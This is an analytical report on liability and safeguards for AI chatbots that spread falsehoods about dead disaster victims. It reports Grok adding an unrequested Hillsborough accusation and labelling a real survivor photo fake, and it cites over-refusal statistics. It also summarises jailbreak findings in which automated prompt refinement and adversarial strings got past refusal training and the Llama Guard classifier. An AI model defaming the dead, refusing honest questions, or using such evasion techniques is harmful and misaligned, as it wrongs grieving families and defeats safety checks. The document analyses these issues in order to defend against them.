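Since most precautions only reduce a risk, the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the harm it would prevent. Take Volokh's idea of automatically rechecking accusations, and apply it to answers about people who died in disasters. All of the following numbers are invented for illustration:

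- The chatbot gives 2 million such answers a year.
- One in 1,000 falsely blames the dead person, which makes 2,000 false accusations.
- One in 50 of those reaches a close relative, so 40 families see one.
- The average harm to a family, including distress, treatment and the time spent seeking a correction, is worth £10,000.
- The recheck catches 60% of the false accusations.

The expected harm to relatives is 40 × £10,000 = £400,000 a year, of which the recheck prevents £240,000. Suppose the recheck costs £120,000 a year: £60,000 for computing (3p an answer), £40,000 for staff, and £20,000 for the value of true answers it wrongly blocks. It then prevents twice as much harm as it costs, so a company that left it out would be negligent under Hand's formula, if it owed the families a duty.

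The result depends heavily on the guesses. If only one false accusation in 100 reached a relative, the recheck would prevent £120,000 of harm, which is exactly what it costs. Nobody has measured that proportion. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the dead person and to the public record, and including it would strengthen the case for the precaution.

Suppose the company pays only when the law requires it to. In a common-law country, perhaps one in 20 of these answers also accuses a living person who could sue, and courts award that person the same £10,000. The recheck then saves the company 5% of £240,000, or £12,000 a year. If the company compared this saving with the £120,000 cost, it would leave the recheck out, even though families would suffer £240,000 of avoidable harm. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) discusses liability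 as an incentive to invest in safety, and in this example excluding the dead removes most of that incentive.

The dead may benefit from precautions that companies take for the living. A company that already rechecks accusations against living people has little reason to build a separate system to identify the dead and skip them. Excluding the dead matters more for precautions that only they need, such as a complaints process for relatives or a file of official findings about past disasters. Bad publicity also gives companies a reason to take care, but mostly when the victim is famous or a football club complains.

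Strict liability would not change the decision about the recheck. If the company had to compensate every family, it would pay £120,000 for the recheck and £160,000 for the remaining harm, which is still less than the £400,000 it would pay without the recheck. But strict liability would give the company its own reason to look for the best precaution, whereas under negligence the families usually have to identify one and show that it was reasonable. It might also lead the company to stop answering questions about disasters altogether, because the company would have to pay for every error but wouldn't bear the public's loss if it stopped answering.

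### Dividing responsibility

After the football posts, Grok produced the defence "No initiation of harm on my end", on the ground that users had asked for vulgar posts. Charlotte Hennessy, whose father died at Hillsborough, has pointed out that there was a human behind the request. The user did start it, and we excuse that person too easily if we discuss only the machine.

The person who starts a harm is rarely the only one responsible for it. If a customer orders an abusive leaflet and the printer adds an accusation of manslaughter, the printer can't blame the customer for the addition. The same applies to Grok's accusation against the Liverpool fans, which its user hadn't asked for. The user who called Diogo Jota a "brother killer", however, made the false accusation first, so bears much more of the responsibility for it.

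| Party | Hallucination about Anna Keller | Solicited post about Hillsborough |
|---|---|---|
| User | Nothing for an honest question; some if they spread the answer despite good reason to doubt it | Most of the blame for the abuse, and some for the accusation |
| Developer | Most of it, for how the model handles missing information | A large share, for a model that complied and added the accusation |
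| Deployer | Some, if it presented the answer as reliable or ignored complaints | A large share, if it chose an abusive style or let the chatbot post publicly without checks |
| Platform | Little until somebody reports the post | More, if it promoted the post or left it up after a report |

Courts can hold several parties liable for the same damage, and blaming the user more doesn't require blaming the developer less. *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tenzer, 2023) considers the fault of both AI's creators and the users who spread its output. Lidsky and Daves would treat careless users like incompetent journalists who pass on a story from an unreliable source. That seems fair for someone who posts an accusation to thousands of people, but harsh for a relative who forwards a worrying answer to ask whether it's true.

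Developers have a better excuse when another company deploys their model in a way they couldn't have expected. The UK taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for unforeseeable harm further along the supply chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, false accusations against disaster victims and requests for abusive content are hardly unforeseeable. xAI couldn't have used this excuse anyway, because it deployed Grok itself.

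### What a duty to relatives might contain

The least demanding duty would be to let relatives report a falsehood without opening an account, and to have a person at the company read the report. Relatives would supply the question, the AI's answer and some evidence, such as an accident report. If the dead person has no surviving relatives, a friend or anyone else with good evidence could complain. The deployer should run this service because the public knows its name, and it should pass any problem it can't fix to the developer. The Munich publishers' first letter to Google went to an address where the company didn't process complaints, which this duty ought to prevent.

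A second duty would be to correct falsehoods within a set time. A company might have 24 hours to deal with a public post from its own account and seven days to take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from repeating a claim. Those periods are suggestions, and how well such corrections work is a technical question. If the claim came back, the family could reopen the complaint without sending the evidence again. A company that had made a serious attempt to stop the claim wouldn't be in breach just because a differently worded question produced it again.

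The company would also need a rule for deciding what to correct. It should block any accusation for which it could find no source. If a competent inquiry had rejected an accusation, the chatbot could still describe it but would have to include the rejection. If credible sources disagreed, the answer should include the disagreement.

Extra care after an attack or disaster is harder to define. For the first two weeks, for example, a company could stop its chatbot from naming a suspect before the police do, or from calling a victim's injuries fake without strong evidence. It could also give police and hospitals an urgent contact. Such rules would have applied to Grok's reply about the wounded Bondi survivor. But if they began only after a certain number of deaths, they would not have covered the killing of Charlie Kirk, when chatbots reportedly named an innocent man. A better trigger might be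 any violent death that causes a sudden rise in questions. The company would still have to notice the event within minutes, when falsehoods are already spreading.

A regulator could enforce these duties without giving families a right to damages. Lawmakers could also offer a safe harbour, so that a company which met the duties wouldn't have to pay for errors nobody had reported. I think that would be a reasonable exchange for most relatives, who mainly need the falsehood to stop. It would be a poor one for a survivor who lost a job before discovering the error, so the safe harbour shouldn't replace existing defamation claims.

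### Objections

If developers had to block false statements in response to complaints, some people would send false complaints. The family of a dead abuser might call the accusations lies, and a company with thousands of complaints might find it easier to block a statement than to investigate it. Copyright law's takedown system has had this problem for years. It would help to require evidence, penalize people who knowingly make false complaints, and keep a public record of what each company blocks. A company should also be free to reject a complaint if it can cite a credible source. Some true statements would still be blocked, particularly about obscure people whom nobody else was ready to defend.

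Official findings can be wrong. In 2000, the official finding still blamed the dead Mull of Kintyre pilots, so these duties would have been little use to their families. A duty to block everything that contradicted an inquiry would have blocked the families' own objections. A chatbot should therefore report a serious dispute instead of treating the latest finding as beyond question.

The risk to history and satire is smaller if the duties cover only statements that a reader would take as fact. Historians could publish whatever they liked, a chatbot could still discuss the evidence against Jimmy Savile, and a user could ask for a rude joke about Liverpool's defending. A crude parody that repeats the Hillsborough accusation is a harder case. The user who asked for it may know that it's a joke, but people who see it posted without the request may not, so companies should be stricter about public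 posts than private replies.

In the United States, constitutional law is a more serious obstacle. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that most current proposals would regulate AI output based on its content and would fail the strictest form of judicial review. A duty to correct accusations against the dead would also regulate content. Defamation is an established exception to First Amendment protection, but it protects the living, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a lie doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Requiring developers to provide a way to contact them would be easier to defend than requiring them to block particular statements.

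Ramakrishnan warns of a different danger, that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests how often its model libels disaster victims creates evidence that future claimants could use against it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every large company to run such tests, or by making them a condition of the safe harbour.

Small developers would find some of these duties expensive. In the earlier example, the recheck would cost a company with 1% of the traffic about £800 in computing and wrongly blocked answers, but it might still need £40,000 of staff time. It would prevent £2,400 of harm, so ordinary negligence principles wouldn't require it. The EU directive already exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and a duty to relatives could include the same exemption. A small commercial company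 could still afford to have somebody read emailed complaints, and it could delete a false post from its own account as quickly as a large company could.

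## Which safeguards about real people work?

The best-supported safeguards against invented claims are training a model to decline to answer when it is unsure and having it answer from reliable documents. Software that screens replies for defamation has scored well in its developer's tests, but the leading definitions of defamation cover only living people. No published test measures how often any safeguard stops a false statement about a dead person, so the evidence comes from work on biographies, news and claims about living people.

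### Abstention training

Developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer reliably, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one method. Software took a passage from the training text, had the model write a question about it, and collected several of the model's answers. If the answers were informative but consistently wrong, the developers trained the model to decline the question. They hoped it would also decline other questions on subjects where its answers were unreliable.

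OpenAI's SimpleQA figures suggest that abstaining can prevent many errors without losing many correct answers. GPT-5-mini abstained on about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 75% wrong. GPT-5-mini still answered 22% correctly, almost as many as o4-mini's 24%. The two models differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole gap in error rates.

An experiment on biographies is closer to the problem of false claims about the dead. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a small Llama model write several versions of the same biography. They scored the versions automatically and trained the model to prefer the more accurate ones. The trained model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower than that of Meta's chat version.

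Abstention training does little to prevent a falsehood that appears thousands of times in the training data, such as the police story about Hillsborough, because repetition gives the model high confidence in it. The training also blocks some true answers. Anna Keller's daughter might ask who caused the coach crash and get "I don't know", although the accident report is public. For most families, that would still be much better than a false accusation.

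### Answering from documents

Grounding means having a model answer from documents found by a search tool instead of from memory alone. Many products add links so that users can check the answer. In the February 2026 test on BBC news, models nearly always extracted the right answer once they had the right source, so the search was the weaker part.

Grounding can also help against deliberate lies. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than ordinary search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because people see them without choosing to use a chatbot.

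Citations are less reliable than they look. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four early AI search products and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the larger 2025 study by European broadcasters, reported that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems. Some of the errors in an earlier BBC study concerned people who had recently died. Nieman Lab reported that Perplexity gave the wrong date for the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley and misquoted a published statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne.

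The quality of the documents a model is given seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models labeled political claims. From memory, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Models with advanced reasoning gained only 0.06. Built-in web search wasn't enough either, but performance improved when the researchers supplied selected evidence from fact-checkers. The task was hard because the labels had several shades between true and false, but the selected evidence made it easier because it often contained the verdict.

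A developer could do something similar for disasters by keeping a file of inquiry reports and inquest findings and making the model consult it. For Hillsborough, the file would include the 2016 inquest jury's finding that supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the danger. The file would miss any disaster that nobody had investigated, and it would repeat an inquiry's mistakes. Before 2011, for example, it would have repeated the finding, since set aside, that blamed the pilots for the Mull of Kintyre helicopter crash. It could also leave out true accounts that exist only in survivors' memories.

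### A second model as a checker

A company can have a second model, or a second run of the same one, check a draft before the user sees it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model write a biography, list questions that would test its claims, answer each question separately, and then revise the text. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from about 56% to 71%, which still left more than a quarter of the claims in the revised text unsupported.

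The checker works better when it can consult documents. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) threw out any claim it couldn't support from Wikipedia and added facts it had retrieved. In simulated conversations, 97.3% of its claims were accurate. It was slightly more accurate than GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, on well-known subjects and almost 39 percentage points more accurate on obscure ones. Most disaster victims have no Wikipedia page, so the system would often have nothing to check against.

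Without documents to check against, the result can depend on which model does the checking. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, had five leading models rate about 1,000 user-submitted claims on a scale from true to false, and they failed to agree on 63%. Some disagreements may have been small, such as "false" against "mostly false", and Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that one model isn't enough. But a disagreement between models can serve as a warning. If one model writes that Keller grabbed the steering wheel and another finds no support for it, the product can leave the sentence out.

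A checker adds cost and delay, and it will sometimes delete a true claim that it can't confirm. It also can't correct an error that both models learned from the same text.

### Correcting a single fact inside a model

Relatives would probably most like the company to correct one falsehood permanently. Researchers have tried to do this through model editing, which changes a small part of the model's internal numbers to change its answer to a particular question. They reported success rates of around 96% in early tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that those tests had given the model part of the correct answer while it was responding. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, the average success rate fell to 38.5%. The methods also failed badly after about 1,000 edits to the same model, a number that a popular chatbot could need within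 weeks.

Even a successful edit may not change the answers to related questions. If a developer changes the answer to "Who caused the coach crash?", the model might still name Keller when somebody asks why the passengers died. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found this kind of inconsistency in the editing methods they tested. They got the best results with a much simpler approach, putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the model unchanged, which is another argument for a file of official findings.

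Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model instead of replacing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models retained about 21% of the material they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, so unlearning had apparently hidden much of the information rather than removing it.

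Unlearning is also poorly suited to hallucinations. The model may never have stored a claim that Keller caused the crash, so there may be nothing to remove, and with less information about her it might invent something else. Unlearning suits the Hillsborough accusation slightly better, because that appears in training text. But removing the accusation would also leave the model unable to explain that the police had lied.

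### Full Fact's questions before and after a correction

To test whether published fact-checks help chatbots that can search the web, Full Fact (2026) repeated its questions to Grok, ChatGPT and the Gemini models after each fact-check came out. It listed six mistakes in this second round. In five, a model repeated its earlier error. In the sixth, Grok falsely stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

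All five repeated errors concerned pictures or videos. For example, two Gemini models still treated a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Another Gemini model still called genuine footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The models may have judged the images by looking at them and not found the fact-check article. If so, a fact-check may help someone accused in words more than someone like the wounded Bondi survivor, whose real photograph Grok labelled fake.

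ChatGPT made several of the errors in the first round but is not in the second list. That is encouraging, but nobody can calculate how often a fact-check led to a correction, because the total number of questions is unknown. The test also covered only claims that Full Fact had chosen to check, and Full Fact would rarely check a false claim about an obscure passenger.

A chatbot's answer can also change from day to day without any correction. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the replies to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive civic questions. But some presented old information as current, and one stopped giving a correct answer it had given before. A relative who checks once and finds the falsehood gone therefore can't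 be sure it won't return.

### Refusal training and system instructions

Grounding and abstention won't stop a user who wants a falsehood. Developers deal with such requests mainly through refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining examples of harmful requests. This works well on plain requests that resemble the examples and less well when someone rewords them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which software improved the prompts after each refusal. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

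Users got the football posts without anything so elaborate, so xAI apparently either had not trained Grok to refuse that kind of request or had trained it to comply.

Refusal training also blocks harmless questions. For a test called *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that superficially resembled dangerous ones, including questions about historical acts of violence. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, compared with about 6% for GPT-4. These models are old, and developers have since worked on the problem. The risk still matters for disasters, because almost any honest question about one mentions death, and often blame.

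A system instruction is text that the company adds to every conversation before the user's message. It can have a powerful effect on a model's answers within minutes, without retraining. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed outdated instructions, active for 16 hours, that had encouraged it to be blunt and not to fear causing offence, and removed them. An instruction such as "Don't blame victims for a disaster unless an official inquiry did" would be quick to add, but no published test shows how often a model would follow it. A user can also argue against an instruction, and a long conversation can weaken its effect.

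### Classifiers that protect only the living

A classifier is a separate model that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe. The company can then block the reply. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely available family of classifiers, and its categories of unsafe content include defamation. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* limits the defamation category to provably false content that would probably damage the reputation of "a real, living person".

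Meta took its categories from MLCommons, an industry association whose AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots with thousands of harmful prompts. AILuminate goes further in excluding the dead. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a reply is unacceptable only if it concerns a living person, and acceptable replies may include damaging falsehoods about a fictional character or anyone dead for at least 25 years.

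People who died within the past 25 years are on neither list. The benchmark's rules therefore have odd results for Hillsborough. A chatbot may falsely accuse the people who died in 1989, and only the survivors are protected. Neither list covers Andrew Devine, who died of his injuries in 2021. The hate category wouldn't help either, because it covers attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion and expressly permits demeaning people for other reasons.

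These tools therefore have the same gap as the common law, which does not treat falsehoods about the dead as defamation. A developer could get the best possible grade for defamation even if its chatbot freely invented crimes and attributed them to dead people. Following the legal definition is a sensible way for a company to avoid lawsuits, but the definition is a poor guide to which falsehoods hurt people.

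#### Detection rates

The only published score specifically for defamation appears to be in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, by Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), who built a version of the classifier for conversations with images. On Meta's internal test, it scored 0.967 for defamatory replies on a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $R$, or recall, is the share of defamatory replies that the classifier caught, and $P$, or precision, is the share of replies flagged as defamatory that really were. Chi and colleagues don't give the two figures separately for defamation. But even with perfect precision ($P = 1$), an F1 of 0.967 would require a recall of about 0.94, so the classifier caught at least about 94% of the defamatory replies in that test.

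The score is high, but the classifier's only input is the conversation. It can detect that a sentence accuses someone of a crime, but it has no evidence of whether the accusation is true. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* acknowledges that detecting defamation may require up-to-date factual knowledge and recommends more complex systems where the risk is serious. The score may mean that the false accusations in Meta's test were easy to recognise.

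Scores across all categories vary greatly with the test. Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones. NVIDIA, which hosts the newer Llama Guard 4, reports that the model caught 69% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content on a different internal test. NVIDIA says the 69% is four points better than Llama Guard 3's result, so the older model must have caught only about 65% on that test. In seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 caught 43%.

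False alarms matter more when falsehoods are rare. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives 2 million answers a year about people who died in disasters, and 2,000 of those answers contain a false accusation. If Llama Guard 4 covered the dead and performed as it did in Meta's English test, it would catch 1,380 of the accusations and wrongly flag almost 220,000 other answers. Only about one alarm in 160 would be correct. Test sets often contain deliberately difficult examples, so Llama Guard 4 might do better on ordinary questions. Still, a company would be wise to respond to an alarm by checking the sources rather than automatically blocking the answer.

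Meta lets deployers rewrite the definitions, so a company could quickly change "living person" to "person, living or dead". Whether the classifier would then work as well is unknown. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests classifiers on safety policies from several fields, found that Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of breaches of the Florida Bar's rules for lawyers, the larger Llama Guard 3 model caught 38%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. Those rules have little to do with disasters, but the results show that a good score on one set of rules doesn't carry over to another.

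Determined users can also attack the classifier. When Chi and colleagues added computer-generated strings of characters to harmful prompts, the share that the classifier passed as safe rose from 4% to 72%. The attack was less effective when the classifier checked the chatbot's replies, where the share passed as safe rose from 16% to 30%. For solicited falsehoods, this is a good reason to screen the chatbot's replies as well as users' prompts.

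#### What a good AILuminate grade means

AILuminate has a public and a secret set of prompts, each with 1,000 on defamation. A group of AI models judges a chatbot's replies, and the chatbot gets a grade from Poor to Excellent. To get Excellent, it must break the rules in no more than 0.1% of its replies. The other grades depend on how it compares with a reference system. If the reference system produced 20 defamatory replies per 1,000 prompts, a chatbot that produced 10 would be rated Very Good.

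The benchmark counts only harmful replies. A chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade, so the grade doesn't show what a safeguard wrongly blocks. Each test is also a single prompt, although a user who wants an offensive post may keep trying. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the judging models often mistake safe replies for unsafe ones, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

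### Name filters and word filters

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped working whenever its reply was about to include the name "David Mayer". According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a filter outside the model cut off the reply and ended the conversation. Users found five other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct, and had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley.

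OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it removed the block. It didn't explain why the other names were blocked. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* collected theories about the cause of the Mayer block, including erasure requests under European privacy law and a Chechen militant's use of the name as an alias. Nobody confirmed either explanation. The alias had already caused trouble for a theatre historian in Manchester named David Mayer, who died in 2023, and the filter also stopped ChatGPT from discussing him.

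The filter kept ChatGPT from defaming Hood by blocking his name, but that also kept it from saying he was a whistleblower. It affected everyone who shared a blocked name, and Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes such a name. It also let strangers disrupt ChatGPT. One researcher hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture.

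The block didn't apply to companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so the same falsehood could still appear in their products. It also didn't cover everyone who had complained. ChatGPT still wrote the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

A name filter would be a bad remedy for most bereaved families. Blocking "Anna Keller" would hide the accident report that cleared her, along with information about everyone else who shares her name. A name filter also can't block accusations that name nobody, such as "a passenger grabbed the wheel" or the one about Hillsborough. Filtering the specific accusation, as Eugene Volokh has proposed, would block far less.

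xAI may have used a word filter after the football posts, when Sky Sports saw some "vulgar" requests go unanswered. Nobody has published a test, and Grok may have missed those requests for other reasons. If xAI did block the word, a user could replace it with "crude" or simply write "don't hold back", while someone with an innocent question about Vulgar Latin might get no answer.

### Images and voices

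Image and video generators can refuse to depict real people by rejecting prompts that contain famous names, rejecting photographs that users upload, or checking finished pictures for known faces. Rules about names mostly protect celebrities. A model has usually never learned what an ordinary disaster victim looked like, so someone who wants a fake needs to upload a photograph. Limits on uploads are therefore more useful for protecting these victims.

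When OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025, it required living people's consent before others could use their likeness, but let users freely depict "historical figures". Videos of dead celebrities spread within days, and Zelda Williams, the actor Robin Williams's daughter, publicly asked people to stop sending her imitations of her father. In early October OpenAI said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block the figures' likenesses, but it didn't define "recently". On 16 October it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and said that estates and other authorised representatives could opt out.

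An opt-out puts the work on the family, and an offensive video usually exists before anyone thinks to ask. It also covers only one company, so an estate's request to OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, would not have bound any other developer. OpenAI has not published figures on how many requests it received or how well the blocks worked. The block on King also meant that a teacher could no longer use Sora to make a respectful video of him.

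Outside tests have mostly found gaps. In October 2025 NewsGuard asked Sora for videos based on 20 false news claims, and Sora produced videos for 16 of the claims. Reuters tested Grok after xAI restricted sexualised images of real people in January 2026, and reported that Grok still produced them for 45 of 55 prompts in the first batch. Neither test concerned the dead, but a company that can't reliably protect living people who object is unlikely to do better for the dead, who can't object.

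Another approach is to stop a chatbot from identifying people in photographs. Llama Guard 3 Vision treats an attempt to name a real person from a picture as a breach of privacy, whether or not the name is right. This rule would have blocked Grok's claim that a picture of Ahmed al Ahmed, the man who disarmed a Bondi attacker, showed an Israeli hostage. It wouldn't have blocked the claim that the other survivor's wounds were staged, because that claim could be made without naming him. It would also stop a chatbot from helping a historian identify people in an old photograph.

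#### Provenance marks

Provenance marks show where an image or video came from. Some are visible logos, some are data attached to the file, and some are pixel patterns that software can detect but people can't see. Google adds an invisible pattern called SynthID to pictures from its models, including the model that made the red-paint image of the Bondi survivor. The method is already useful in practice. Full Fact has cited SynthID marks in several fact-checks in 2026 as evidence that a picture or video was fake.

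Ordinary viewers benefit less from provenance data and visible logos. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with standard provenance data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about its origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. NewsGuard found that free online tools could remove Sora's visible logo within minutes.

A survivor can't prove that a photograph is genuine by showing that it lacks an AI mark, since many AI tools don't add one. Cameras that sign their pictures could help, but few people at a disaster will be using one. AI tools that assess images may make matters worse. *Fact check* in The Northern Times reported Full Fact's finding that AI Overviews in Google Lens, a tool for searching with a picture, had given misleading information about images supposedly from the Air India crash of June 2025.

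### After publication

Once a false post is public, removing it quickly matters most. Some of Grok's football posts were still up the next day, even though two famous clubs had complained. Few families could expect a faster response. None of the main AI companies appears to publish how long it takes to correct a false statement about a person.

The best evidence on corrections comes from X's Community Notes. Volunteers write the notes, which appear under a post when people who usually disagree find them helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% after a note was attached. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most sharing happens early and a note usually takes hours to appear. Notes can correct a post without removing it,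 but they can't be added to an answer in a private chat.

Some companies have procedures for the hours after an attack. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, share digital fingerprints of an attacker's video so that each platform can find copies. Fingerprints don't work for chatbot replies, because the model can word the same falsehood differently each time. Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that large platforms have crisis plans for sudden increases in illegal content, but most falsehoods about victims aren't illegal in Britain.

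The simplest crisis procedure for a chatbot is to answer fewer questions. In May 2024 Google said that it aimed not to show AI Overviews on "hard news topics", where accuracy and freshness are important. An Overview about Charlie Kirk reportedly still appeared after his killing in September 2025, so either the rule had changed or the system failed to recognise a major news story. Nobody has published a measurement of how reliably such a rule works. The rule would also withhold useful information, such as the number survivors' relatives should call.

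### What the companies' policies say about the dead

The five companies' published rules mostly restrict what users may do, and few mention the dead. The table uses the versions in force during 2025.

| Company | Main rules on real people | Do they name the dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No misleading information that targets a person, and no harassment | No |
| OpenAI | No defamation, and no realistic likeness without consent if it could mislead people | Only in Sora's rule for estates |
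| Google | No harassment, and no impersonation intended to deceive | Yes, for impersonation |
| Meta | No defamatory content or unauthorised impersonation with Llama models | No |
| xAI | No violation of a person's privacy or right of publicity | No |

Google's policy bans undisclosed impersonation of an individual, "living or dead", in order to deceive. This would cover a fake recording of Keller confessing that she grabbed the wheel, but not a chatbot's answer that she did. Anthropic's rule uses the general word "person", which could include the dead. Anthropic also published instructions for its Claude 4 models to avoid putting invented quotations from real public figures into persuasive writing. That wording doesn't exclude the dead either, but it wouldn't cover an ordinary victim, who isn't a public figure.

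Social networks' rules for posts are more specific. Meta has banned posts that harass survivors of violent tragedies, or their families, by claiming they are lying about what happened. X's rules have prohibited abusive denial of mass killings, including claims that victims are "actors". X has also let close relatives ask it to remove images of a family member's death. Grok's reply about the Bondi survivor, which appeared on X, arguably broke X's own rules. Applying these rules to the companies' own chatbots would be an improvement, but the rules would still not cover a polite false statement that a dead passenger caused a crash.

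### The safeguards ranked

The ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that each safeguard reduces falsehoods or their spread. A low rank can mean that test results were disappointing or that nobody has tested the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | What it misses | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answering from reliable documents | Several independent tests, including some on news | People and events with no good source | True accounts that the documents omit |
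| 2. Abstention training | Developers' figures and an experiment on biographies | Lies that training text often repeats | True answers about obscure people |
| 3. Notes on public posts | A large study of X | Private answers, and people who saw the post early | Almost nothing |
| 4. Output classifiers | Meta's own tests, with one score for defamation | The dead, by definition | Accurate reports of wrongdoing |
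| 5. Refusal training | Benchmarks, mostly with simple prompts | Reworded requests | Honest questions about violent events |
| 6. A second model without documents | Gains on biographies, but frequent disagreement on real claims | Errors that both models share | True claims that the checker doubts |
| 7. Provenance marks | Regular use by fact-checkers | Text, and images from tools that add no mark | Nothing |
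| 8. Blocks on depicting real people | Small tests that mostly found gaps | Private individuals and look-alikes | Satire and educational videos |
| 9. Model editing and unlearning | Laboratory tests with poor results | Differently worded questions | Related true facts |
| 10. System instructions | Individual incidents | Users who argue or persist | Depends on the wording |
| 11. Name and word filters | Individual incidents | Accusations that use other words | Everyone with the same name |
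| 12. Crisis procedures for chatbots | No published test | Events that the system fails to recognise | Useful emergency information |
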